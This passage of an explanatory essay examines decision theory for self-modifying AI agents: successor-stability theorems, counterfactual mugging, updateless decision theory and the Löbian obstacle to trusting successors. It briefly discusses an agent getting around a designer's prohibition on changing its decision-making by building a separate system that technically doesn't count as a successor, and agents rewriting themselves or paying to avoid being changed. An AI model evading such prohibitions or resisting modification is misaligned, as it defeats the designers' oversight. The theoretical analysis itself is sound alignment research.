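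In another respect the definition is looser, because a ranked series can violate continuity. Suppose the possible outcomes are death, no change and winning £100. An agent's first utility scores death below the other two, which it scores equally, and its second utility scores winning £100 above no change. This agent would refuse a gamble that pays £100 but carries a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Continuity requires some gamble between £100 and death to be exactly as good as no change. No such gamble exists for this agent, because any chance of death makes a gamble worse than no change, while a certain £100 is better.

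This agent is stable under the theorem, so stability does not guarantee the single utility function of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Some people knowingly accept rankings of this kind because they think some harms are infinitely worse than others. But in practice, almost any action slightly changes the probability of death, so the agent would hardly ever use its second utility.

The theorem also has a converse: every EU maximiser in this ranked sense is stable. Let scenario s have probability pₛ, let Lₛ be the lottery the leader would produce there, and let Mₛ be the lottery some other candidate would produce. The leader maximises in each scenario, so EU(Lₛ) is at least EU(Mₛ) every time. Weighting by the probabilities and adding up gives

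p₁EU(L₁) + p₂EU(L₂) + … ≥ p₁EU(M₁) + p₂EU(M₂) + …

A valid successor is therefore at least as good as any rival by the first utility. If a rival ties with it on the first, the same reasoning applies to the second utility, and so on. Candidates that tie on every utility produce identical lotteries, so it doesn't matter which one the leader appoints.

### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond reached a similar result in 1988 without any successors. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026), a post with the same title as Hammond's paper, contains a summary that the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond called very good. Hammond's theory concerns decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events with consequences at the tips. At each choice point, a rule marks one or more options as acceptable.

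Hammond makes three main assumptions:

- If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.
- The agent chooses node by node, which ensures that its plans agree with what it will later do.
- The rule covers every logically possible finite tree.

Independence follows from comparing two decision trees. Suppose an agent would choose X over Y. In the first tree, a coin toss comes first. On heads the agent chooses between X and Y, and on tails it gets Z. After heads, only X and Y lie ahead, so the agent chooses X, and its behaviour in the whole tree amounts to a coin toss between X and Z. In the second tree, the agent chooses first, between a coin toss for X or Z and a coin toss for Y or Z. Both trees make the same lotteries achievable, so the agent must choose the toss for X or Z here too, as independence requires.

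To get a single utility function, Hammond separately assumes continuity, which means that a small change in the odds never suddenly makes an acceptable option unacceptable. Neither his approach nor the succession theorem derives continuity from consistency over time. But Hammond's rule can accept several options at once, so it allows for a paperclip maximiser that doesn't care about staples or drawing pins.

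A succession setup has the same structure as Hammond's first tree: chance selects a situation, and then someone acts in it. Hammond assumes that the agent's later choices will match its plan. In the succession theorem, the leader can appoint a successor that will act differently, and a leader that would do so counts as unstable. The theorem therefore gives a reason for Hammond's assumption, because an agent whose later choices conflict with its plans would replace itself if it could. Both results still exclude resolute choice, in which an agent follows a plan made before the toss even if it would choose differently when starting from a later point. Hammond excludes it by having the agent choose node by node. The post's first axiom rules it out because a resolute agent's behaviour depends on an earlier plan as well as on the current list.

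A commenter on Grilo's post pointed out that Hammond's theorem shows only that an observer can describe the agent's behaviour as if it had complete preferences. It doesn't show that the agent should be able to compare all its options when it decides. Grilo agreed. The succession theorem has the same limit, because an agent that cannot compare two jobs still has to do something when it is offered both.

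### A special rule for choosing successors

The agent that always takes action 1 fails because it responds only to the lotteries and ignores who the candidates are. Suppose we also require it to appoint a successor that behaves as it does. It will then pass the test in every succession setup. But this rule lets almost any pattern of behaviour last. For example, the agent that aims for 12 will also pass, because it will turn down the candidate worth 12 and appoint one that behaves like itself, worth 9.5.

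Such an agent breaks the first axiom, because its behaviour depends on whether it is choosing a successor or a piece of fruit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule it out. This matters for AI because the extra rule seems realistic. Designers might give a system a standing prohibition on changing how it makes decisions.

A defender of the theorem could reply that the agent has a motive to get around the prohibition, for instance by building a separate system that technically doesn't count as a successor, because the agent that aims for 12 settles for 9.5 when it could have had exactly 12. This reply is convincing if the agent judges the rule purely by its results, but such an agent already satisfies the first axiom when it chooses a successor. If the agent treats the prohibition as binding in itself, the lower value gives it no reason to get around it. The designers would then have to make the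 prohibition cover everything they want it to cover, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they can.

The first axiom also excludes agents that take earlier events into account. Some agents with gaps in their preferences avoid money pumps by remembering what they have already turned down, so they can choose differently from the same list of options at different times. Someone who keeps a promise to their own disadvantage may also choose differently from the same list than they would have without the promise.

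The axiom alone, however, does not imply a utility function. The agents that aim for 12 or always take action 1 satisfy it without having one. *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, by the economist Andrés Perea, makes the related point that a player's preferences in a game can depend only on consequences without coming from a utility function on consequences, though preferences that do come from such a function always depend only on consequences. In the succession theorem, the utilities come from combining the axiom with stability.

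### What may count as an outcome

Describing outcomes in more detail lets a theorist apply the first axiom to more agents, including the one that refuses to lie. Peterson (2008) explains that the theorist need only count the lie as part of the outcome and give it a low utility.

A reader of the LessWrong post argued that the first axiom is either trivial or false, depending on what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone likes climbing mountains for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assigns utilities to propositions, so an outcome can be "I climb the mountain and the weather is sunny". The axiom then holds automatically, because the outcome includes the climb. If outcomes include only what the climb causes, the axiom is false of this person, who may prefer climbing to another action with the same effects.

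The theorem's author replied that the trivial reading isn't available. In the proof, outcomes are elements of a finite set, and the agent must have a response to every scenario that can be constructed from them. If climbing is an action and "I don't climb the mountain and the weather is sunny" is an outcome, then in some scenario climbing is certain to lead to that outcome, which is a contradiction. The author suggested treating signals to the muscles as the actions and the climb as a possible result, since most sequences of signals would leave a person lying at the foot of the mountain. The author also granted that it is probably reasonable to insist on caring about actions themselves, but said that doing so breaks the theorem, and that theorems about behaviour alone cannot fully describe human values.

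The reader was not satisfied. Decision theorists usually use "action" to mean something like "taking an umbrella". Even if actions are defined as muscle signals, the problem returns, because someone may simply want to move their legs after a long flight.

The exchange shows that two of the theorem's premises are in tension. Describing outcomes in more detail makes it easier for an agent to satisfy the first axiom but harder to construct every scenario. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, raises the same problem for the argument from the four axioms. If an outcome must specify everything an agent cares about, perhaps including the choices it made along the way, many lotteries over outcomes may make no sense. Money-pump arguments also often require the same outcome to occur at two different points in a decision tree, which may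 then be impossible.

Schwarz suggests a partial repair, which assumes that one correct rule turns beliefs and desires into choices, whatever the desires are. We can then test candidate rules on an agent that cares only about money, for which all the lotteries make sense. If only EU maximisation passes, the correct rule must agree with it in these cases, and EU maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that does. A defender of the succession theorem could make the same argument with a paperclip maximiser. But someone who thinks that honesty works differently from a taste for paperclips will reject the assumption that one rule covers every kind of desire. Honesty may work differently in an AI system that refuses to lie regardless of the consequences.

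The restriction to finitely many outcomes is less serious. The separation argument works in a finite number of dimensions, but with infinitely many outcomes two convex sets can be disjoint and still have no such surface between them. The theorem therefore cannot handle infinite amounts of value. For most purposes a theorist can divide the possible futures into a large but finite number of groups, as the author recommends. The groups must be fine enough to capture whatever the agent cares about. If we recorded paperclips only to the nearest thousand, a paperclip maximiser might respond differently to lists that looked the same to us, and so appear to violate the first axiom.

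### How many setups an agent will meet

In the theorem, an agent counts as stable only if it is stable in every succession setup, including many it will never meet. Suppose the agent that aims for 12 only ever has options worth 12 or less. Mixtures of these options are also worth 12 or less, so the option closest to 12 is always the one with the highest value, and the agent will always appoint its own kind. An observer who had seen only these choices would take it for a maximiser, but it would choose an option worth 12 over one worth 15.

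Agents that do not look like maximisers can survive in the same way if they seldom choose successors. The argument that unstable kinds of agent are a passing phase is therefore too weak to support the theorem. It rules out only agents that fail in the setups they actually encounter, and those setups could be few.

The post's author accepts that people choose successors no more often than they meet money pumps, but hopes that a similar theorem will apply to ordinary thinking. People constantly settle on a plan, observe something, and then act on both. Choosing the plan is a little like choosing the future self who will respond to the observation. The author lists several reasons this comparison may fail, however. People have preferences about their own thoughts, they don't consider the whole tree of possibilities before choosing a thought, and they have to work out the relevant lotteries themselves.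 Thinking also improves their predictions, so the probabilities of later observations may depend on which thought they choose.

### The odds, and whether the successor can change them

The leader in the theorem knows the probability of each scenario, the lottery for each action and how every candidate would behave. This excludes an agent that can say only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%, because it has no definite list of lotteries to respond to. Hammond's approach is more general here. Some branches of his trees carry no probabilities, and with an additional assumption he derives them from the agent's behaviour: if the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to the choice. (He also has to assume that the same consequences are available in every state, and that the agent ranks at least three of them differently.)

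The probability of each scenario must also be the same whoever the leader appoints. The proof that EU maximisers are stable depends on this, because it compares the leader's results with a rival's in each scenario, using the same probabilities for both. The comparison fails if a successor can affect which scenarios it will face. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can appoint a faithful copy, which would gain control of one factory and make 100 paperclips. Another candidate would waste 30% of its capacity on staples but gain control of ten such factories, so it would make 700 paperclips, and the maximiser would appoint it instead of the copy.

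*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves related results about when a person should delegate decisions to an AI agent. If both would face the same distribution of problems, the person should delegate in every case only if their values are almost perfectly aligned. This resembles the succession theorem, where the odds of each scenario are fixed and a maximiser has no reason to appoint anyone with different priorities. If the agent's greater reach changes which problems it faces, the person has to compare expected values, and a capable but misaligned agent can have a higher expected value than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach.

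A successor can change the odds through its predictability as well as its reach. If other people can predict how it will decide, they may offer it different options before it has acted.

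## Agents that would rewrite themselves to stop updating on what they observe

Vladimir Nesov posed the following problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (LessWrong, 2009). An honest and reliable predictor tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game before, and you will never meet the predictor again.

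Paying looks absurd, because the coin has already landed and the $10,000 is out of reach. Before the toss, it would have looked like a bargain. Someone who would pay on tails could then expect

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950,

while someone who would refuse could expect nothing.

The standard EU maximiser updates its probabilities on each observation and then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose its utility is the amount of money it has. Once it sees tails, it gives heads a probability of zero, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. But if it hears about the game before the toss and can rewrite itself, it compares an expected gain of $4,950 with no gain, and rewrites itself to pay on tails. It would spend almost $4,950 to make this change. The updating maximiser is therefore not reflectively consistent in this situation. It values money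 just as much after the toss as before, but it no longer counts the money it would have had on heads.

A person who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to pay a third party $1,000 if they refused to pay in the game, which would make refusing more expensive than paying. Nesov rules this out by having the player learn of the game only after the toss. An agent that can redesign itself could still prepare for games it has never heard of by adopting a general rule of doing whatever it would earlier have wanted to commit itself to do.

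### When updating costs nothing

In most situations, an EU maximiser has no reason to make such a change. Let π be a policy, and let V(o, a) be the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. If the results of each action depend only on what the agent does after that observation, the policy's expected utility before any observation is

EU(π) = P(o₁)V(o₁, π(o₁)) + P(o₂)V(o₂, π(o₂)) + …

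The agent can maximise each term separately by updating on an observation and then choosing the best action. In counterfactual mugging, what the agent receives on heads depends on what it would do on tails, so the terms are no longer separate. The proof that EU maximisers are stable under the succession theorem also relied on the terms being separate.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right with probability a, whichever kind of agent it faces. An agent that would pay can expect 5,000a − 50 dollars, and one that would refuse can expect 5,000(1 − a), because the predictor sometimes rewards it by mistake. Paying is the better policy whenever a is above 50.5%.

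Which predictors the agent expects to meet matters more. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If the agent will meet this second predictor with probability p and otherwise the first, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. An agent that expected to meet no predictors would be indifferent, and even a small drawback to rewriting itself would deter it.

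Human life has only rough equivalents. Another reader described a lottery with two $100 tickets left, one worth $10,000. A friend buys one for you while you are out, the ticket loses, and the friend asks for the $100 back. Many people would pay, but they also have ordinary reasons to do so, because they want to keep the friend and encourage such favours. Software is easier to predict than a person, since anyone with a copy of its code can run it and see what it does.

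### What a causal decision theorist becomes

A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it causes, and an evidential decision theorist judges it by what it is evidence for. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki article, both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although both would see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay. The causal theorist also has reason to replace itself in situations where it learns nothing new.

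*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers an agent that will play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent uses causal decision theory, it reasons that its move can't affect its copy's move. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields an expected 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, and both get 1.

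If the agent can rewrite itself before anyone copies it, the copy will inherit the change. The agent then compares the 2 it gets if both cooperate with the 1 it gets if both defect, and makes itself cooperate. If it gets the chance only after the copying, it declines, because it now regards the copy's decision as independent of its own and expects to gain by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent's preferences are the same at both times. Its standard for judging choices has changed, because it always considers only what its choice will cause from then on.

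The causal theorist will therefore rewrite itself at time t to act from then on in whatever way has the best consequences according to its causal reasoning at t. The successor will cooperate with copies made after t but defect against older ones. Its behaviour will thus depend on when its predecessor first gained the ability to rewrite itself, which seems odd for a rational agent.

The dependence can be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an agent that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher, who has read the agent's code, foresees this and releases the virus.

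If the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, it will make itself refuse, and the researcher will leave it alone. If the researcher already has the original code, the agent can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides, but the researcher will predict whether the original code leads to such a rewrite. As a causal decision theorist, the agent treats this prediction as a fact about a separate copy, which its own choice can't influence. It concludes that making itself refuse would only expose it to the larger loss, so it stays vulnerable. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid being changed into an agent that refuses.

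Self-modification therefore removes only some of the causal theorist's problems. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't rely on a system to correct its own bad decision theory, because it will judge each proposed correction by that same theory.

### Choosing policies by expected utility

The mild conclusion from these cases is that expected utility maximisation survives if the agent applies it to policies. An agent is updateless if it chooses the policy that looks best before it has observed anything and then keeps to it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formula. Let f be a policy, which assigns an output to every possible input, and let E be a complete history of what happens. The agent computes

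EU(f) = the sum over all E of M(f, E)U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability it gives to E if it follows f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. It finds the policy f\* with the highest total, and when it receives an input X, it returns f\*(X). In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying scores 4,950 and the policy of refusing scores 0, so on tails the agent pays. It has no reason to appoint a different kind of successor later, because it always judges policies from the same starting point.

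An updateless agent still learns from what it observes. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an urn with five red balls and five white ones. As someone draws the balls one by one, an AI must state the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher for more accurate probabilities. The best policy is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as if the agent had updated. More generally, an agent that selects policies can always choose one that imitates updating, as Soares and Fallenstein note, but an updating agent can't always imitate an agent that selects policies.

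A causal theorist that selected policies would still give in to the researcher who already had its original code. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's post, therefore also has the agent treat its choice as settling what its algorithm outputs wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a copy or a predictor's simulation. The agent cooperates with its copy because joint cooperation yields 2 and joint defection yields 1. To reason like this in general, it must work out what would be true if its algorithm gave an output that it doesn't actually give. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory account of this.

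Some philosophers see no conflict between updating and updateless theories, because one is about which action is best now and the other is about which policy is best overall. Abram Demski disagrees in *coherent care*, arguing that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set some of those decisions against others. A related defence of standard decision theory is that a disaster doesn't count against a rule if the rule leads to it only for agents that can't bind themselves in advance. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and should be rejected.

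We don't need to settle this dispute to assess the stability defence. Even if refusing after tails is perfectly rational, an agent that can rewrite itself and expects to meet such predictors will bind itself in advance not to refuse, and so stop being an updating maximiser. Showing that updating is rational therefore doesn't give us a reason to expect the agent to keep doing it.

Demski, though sympathetic to updateless decision theory, emphasises a drawback of the mild conclusion. The agent must keep judging its policies by its prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with before it observes anything, whereas an updating agent needs only its present probabilities. It is also unclear how much an agent should know at the starting point. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is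 odd. The agent will pay if its prior leaves the digit uncertain, but refuse if its prior already includes the fact that the digit is odd.

This drawback also affects anyone using the model to predict an AI system. An observer who saw the agent only when the coin landed tails would see it give away $100 for nothing. To recognise it as an EU maximiser, the observer would have to know its prior and what it thought predictors would do.

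### The axiom that Wei Dai doubted

Updateless decision theory grew partly out of doubts about independence. In June 2009, two months before *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai published *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, rather than what the world is like. Dai argued that independence makes sense when the probabilities concern which possible world is real. Only one world is real, so what would have happened in the others shouldn't affect what you prefer in this one. But what happens in one place can easily affect what you prefer in another place in the same world.

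In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep. You and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, and each is equally likely to work. Because you and your copy are identical and in identical rooms, you will both press the same button. Pressing A or B therefore succeeds half the time, while pressing C always succeeds.

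If you think you are equally likely to be the original or the copy, button C looks like a coin toss between vaccine A and vaccine B. You are indifferent between the two vaccines, so the independence axiom implies that the coin toss is no better than either. Yet C is clearly best. One remedy is to describe outcomes globally, for example as "both of us get vaccine A". But then pressing a button has the same result whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

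Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because a mind that can reason about what would have happened can make different possible worlds affect each other. He suggested that independence is an approximation that works while no one is intelligent enough to do this well. A comment under the post gives an example that we can put into numbers. A coin toss determines which of two agents will exist, and that agent can produce either 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. Before the toss, we can expect 5 units of each kind if each agent would serve itself, and 15 of each if each would serve the other because it predicts that the other would have done the same.

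Another reader objected that a theorist whose possible futures interact has described the outcomes wrongly, and should correct them rather than reject independence. The objection has some force against using counterfactual mugging as a counterexample, since the case does not in itself violate independence. An agent prefers keeping $100 to paying it, yet prefers the whole package that includes paying. These preferences would violate independence only if both packages contained the same third lottery, but heads brings $10,000 in one package and nothing in the other. An EU maximiser can rank the policies without difficulty once we describe each by the full lottery it leads to.

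*Timeline of decision theory* dates *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August 2009, before the theory had its present name. In that post, the agent doesn't know which of several programs describes its universe, and it has preferences about how all of them run. Dai says that if the agent cares about what happens in each program regardless of what happens in the others, we can represent its preferences by a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program might run. In general, though, the utility function applies to a whole list of histories, one for each program.

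This general form gives up independence across possible worlds. The manager described earlier, who has one spare concert ticket, would rather toss a coin than give it to either employee outright. If we treat heads and tails as two programs, a utility function on lists can score "the first employee gets it on heads and the second on tails" above both "the first employee gets it either way" and "the second gets it either way". A function that scores the two histories separately and averages the scores cannot do this if it records only who gets the ticket.

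Dai's agent still maximises expected utility in one respect. It can't work out exactly how every program will run, so it needs probabilities for mathematical facts, such as what a predictor's program will output. Dai's formula averages utilities over these possibilities, but he calls this a temporary placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, known as logical uncertainty. In a later comment, he said that the problem was still open as far as he knew. Expected utility is therefore more provisional in the post that founded updateless decision theory than the later formula suggests.

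### Scott Garrabrant's argument against utility

In the December 2022 discussion, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that updateless agents have no reason to satisfy independence, and so no reason to maximise expected utility at all. He was disputing an argument in Arbital's introductory essay on coherent decisions.

Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair mixed half and half with getting nothing. Now suppose the agent gets nothing if a coin lands tails, and gets whichever option a lever is set to if it lands heads. The lever starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the agent prefers the gamble, so it pays a penny to move the lever. If the coin lands heads, the agent prefers the certain million,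 so it pays another penny to move the lever back, and has spent two pennies to get the option it would have had without paying.

Garrabrant's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The agent moves the lever back only because, after seeing heads, it stops caring about what would have happened on tails.
2. An agent that refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging makes the same move.
3. Agents that can rewrite themselves have a reason to give up this move, so reflectively stable agents are updateless.
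4. An updateless agent with the same preferences moves the lever to the gamble before the toss and leaves it there. It pays one penny for something it wants and never pays the second.
5. The lever argument therefore gives an updateless agent no reason to satisfy independence. Without independence, its preferences may not fit any utility function.

As far as Garrabrant knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies the move in step 1. Hammond's argument and the succession theorem do not escape, since both exclude agents that keep to an earlier plan. Garrabrant was careful to say that rational agents may have a utility function but need not have one. An updateless agent could start with any complete ranking of lotteries, work out the lottery that each policy leads to, and follow the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. The manager could do this by tossing the coin once and handing over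 the ticket. (Garrabrant's own proposal, geometric rationality, also permits a strict preference for such mixtures.)

Counterfactual mugging alone may not support the third step, because it gives an agent a reason to stop updating when someone predicts its choices, and no one predicts anything in the lever game. An agent could conceivably stop updating only around predictors. But an agent with the lever preferences has its own reason to change. Before the toss, it can foresee that it will move the lever back, and it would rather appoint a successor that won't.

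An agent that rewrites itself to stop updating keeps the ranking it started with. An updating EU maximiser will compare possible successors by expected utility, so it will choose one that follows the policy with the highest expected utility. An agent whose ranking violates independence will choose a successor that follows the policy its own ranking favours. The pressure to stop updating therefore gives neither agent a reason to adopt the other's ranking. This undermines the stability defence more directly than counterfactual mugging does, because that defence depends on EU maximisers being under less pressure to change than the alternatives.

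### A single decision has nothing to be coherent with

Nesov replied that the difficulty is more fundamental than independence. We can call decisions coherent or incoherent only if there are several of them, in different situations. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, and everything it does afterwards carries out that choice. To test whether its preferences are coherent, we would have to ask what it would choose if someone prohibited most of its policies just beforehand. That never happens, and the agent's policy doesn't have to provide for it.

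By the same reasoning, transitivity no longer constrains an updateless agent either, since a circular preference shows up only across several choices. The claim that such an agent maximises expected utility also rules out almost nothing. For any single choice from a finite list of lotteries, some utility function makes that choice the unique best, unless the chosen lottery is a mixture of others on the list. The manager's coin toss is such a mixture, so at best it ties with giving the ticket away outright.

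Garrabrant agreed that it is strange to formalise updateless decision theory with expected utility, when that theory leaves so little room to talk about coherence. But Nesov thought that some kind of coherence, as yet unclear, belongs in any decision theory, and he did not conclude that utility is a mistake. Expected utility theory includes updating that it can't justify, and updateless theory has no concept of coherence, so neither is complete enough to refute the other.

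A comment in a related exchange suggested that agents might acquire utility functions before they become updateless. Utility functions make sense for agents that take many actions in many situations and must keep them consistent. Such an agent may then become updateless and keep its utility function. From then on it makes one decision, and its preferences can keep the form of expected utility only because they already had it, since nothing in its new way of deciding explains why they should.

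Another participant thought that Garrabrant had the dependence backwards. They argued that an agent that violates independence will change its mind partway through a plan, so an agent that keeps to its plans must already satisfy independence. This is true of agents that choose afresh at each decision node. But an updateless agent keeps to its plan because it doesn't reconsider, even if its preferences violate independence.

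A subtler version of this reply is that the $4,950 figure is itself an expected value, so if the case for giving up updating depends on averaging over heads and tails, it seems to rely on expected utility from the start. Later participants in the debate devised a symmetrical problem that avoids this objection. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while someone who always refuses ends up with nothing. An updating agent refuses either way, because its payment can't affect what it receives in the world it is in. Always paying gives a better result however the coin lands, so anyone who prefers more money to less has a reason to give up updating here, whether or not they accept independence.

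Updateless agents may be as remote from real AI systems as expected utility maximisers are. When a participant raised this with Garrabrant, he said he did not expect machine-learning systems to be updateless, at least probably not by the time humans lose control of them. Some training methods even discourage updateless behaviour. Value-based reinforcement learning estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation. In repeated rounds of counterfactual mugging, such a system would learn that paying on tails costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it would settle on refusing, even though a policy of paying earns more on average.

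Garrabrant thought a system that could inspect and easily modify itself might quickly become reflectively stable, and therefore updateless. He also thought the reasons to expect such a system to develop a utility function are equally reasons to expect it to stop updating, after which it might have no utility function.

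## Agents that must trust successors they cannot fully predict

The agents discussed so far could work out what each candidate successor would do, but an agent usually can't do this when it wants a successor more capable than itself. If a chess program could predict every move of a stronger program, it could play those moves itself and would already be as strong. So it has to approve the stronger program on general grounds, such as what the program aims for and how it chooses its moves.

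A theory of self-modification must allow for successors whose actions the present agent can't foresee. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called reasoning about such successors Vingean reflection. They argued that the usual framework of expected utility maximisation fails to represent this reasoning, and reviewed work on agents that rely on formal proofs instead.

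### What the classical theory leaves out

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the agent in classical theory as acting on its environment from outside, able to model it in every detail, and never needing to reason about its own parts. A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold a complete model of that world, and it has to treat itself as one more physical object.

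It may even be hard to say where the agent ends. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that was meant to evolve a circuit producing a regular signal. Instead, it used the tracks on its own motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a neglected drawback of thinking with an agent that might overheat and has some options that take more computation than others. A model that represents the agent's choice as a single event with no inner workings leaves out the heat that this computation produces.

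Even ordinary choices become harder to evaluate once the agent is part of the world. If a deterministic agent can prove that it won't take an action, that action has probability zero, so the expected utility given that the agent takes it is undefined. Adding a little randomness may not help. If the agent would take the best action only when cosmic rays disturbed its circuits, taking that action would be evidence of damage, and the agent might wrongly conclude that the action was bad.

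Finally, the theory assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If it knows a successor's code and the situations the successor will face, it knows everything the successor will do, however capable the successor is, so the problem of trusting an unpredictable successor can't arise.

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability depends on this assumption. The argument is that a bookmaker could offer anyone who breaks those laws a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. As Demski points out, this is a fair test only if the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. A bookmaker who has calculated a distant digit of π can win money from someone who hasn't, but this doesn't show that the loser was irrational.

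### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which in turn approve others. The obstacle they found is easiest to see in an agent that acts only when it can prove the action safe. Let T be the formal system in which it looks for proofs. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, and it would like to reason as follows:

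1. If the successor takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second causes the trouble, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem applies to any system that can do basic arithmetic and state facts about its own proofs:

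If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

Since the agent doesn't know which actions its successor will take, it needs the second step for every possible action, including disastrous ones. If T proved "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" about each of them, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove each of them safe, and the agent's rule would allow any action. If T proved the same kind of claim about every statement, including "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1, and therefore every statement. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

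The agent avoids the obstacle if it can foresee each of the successor's actions and prove that each one is safe, because it then doesn't need to assume that whatever T proves is true.

### The derivation

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about T. First, if T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in T. Second, T proves that if A → B and A are both provable in T, then so is B. Third, T proves the first fact about itself, which is written □A → □□A.

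The proof also needs a sentence S that refers to itself. S amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P", and standard methods in logic guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that T proves □P → P. Then T also proves each of the following:

1. S ↔ (□S → P), by the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), because a proof of S can be turned into a proof of □S → P, using line 1.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), by combining proofs.
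4. □S → □□S, by the third fact.
5. □S → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → P, from line 5 and the assumption □P → P.
7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, because T has just proved S.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The derivation does not depend on the content of P or the agent's goals, and T need not be a system for arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once they contain self-referring sentences. In a logic of knowledge, for example, an agent normally knows that whatever it knows is true, and by Löb's theorem this kind of self-endorsement leads to inconsistency. Many models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use these logics.

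### Partial ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be a system T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the agent uses T₀ and can no longer approve a successor on these grounds. Starting with a higher number allows more generations, but each agent still has to build a successor that can prove less, which is a strange restriction on self-improvement.

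Another remedy is to change the logic. A system with self-referring sentences can avoid Löb's theorem only by giving up at least one of the three facts used in the proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two logics that do this and, it argues, still describe humanlike knowledge and belief reasonably well. But the agent loses some ordinary ability to reason about its own reasoning.

A third remedy is to replace proof with probability. Demski says Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But an agent that reasons this way needs probabilities for statements about itself, and ordinary probability theory had no good way to assign them. Reflective oracles, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provide a way by letting any computation look ahead to the output of any other, including itself. Demski's *Seeking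 Collaborators* (2024) objects that such foresight doesn't seem feasible in our universe. The foresight also makes trust too easy, since an agent can safely trust anyone whose every action it can foresee.

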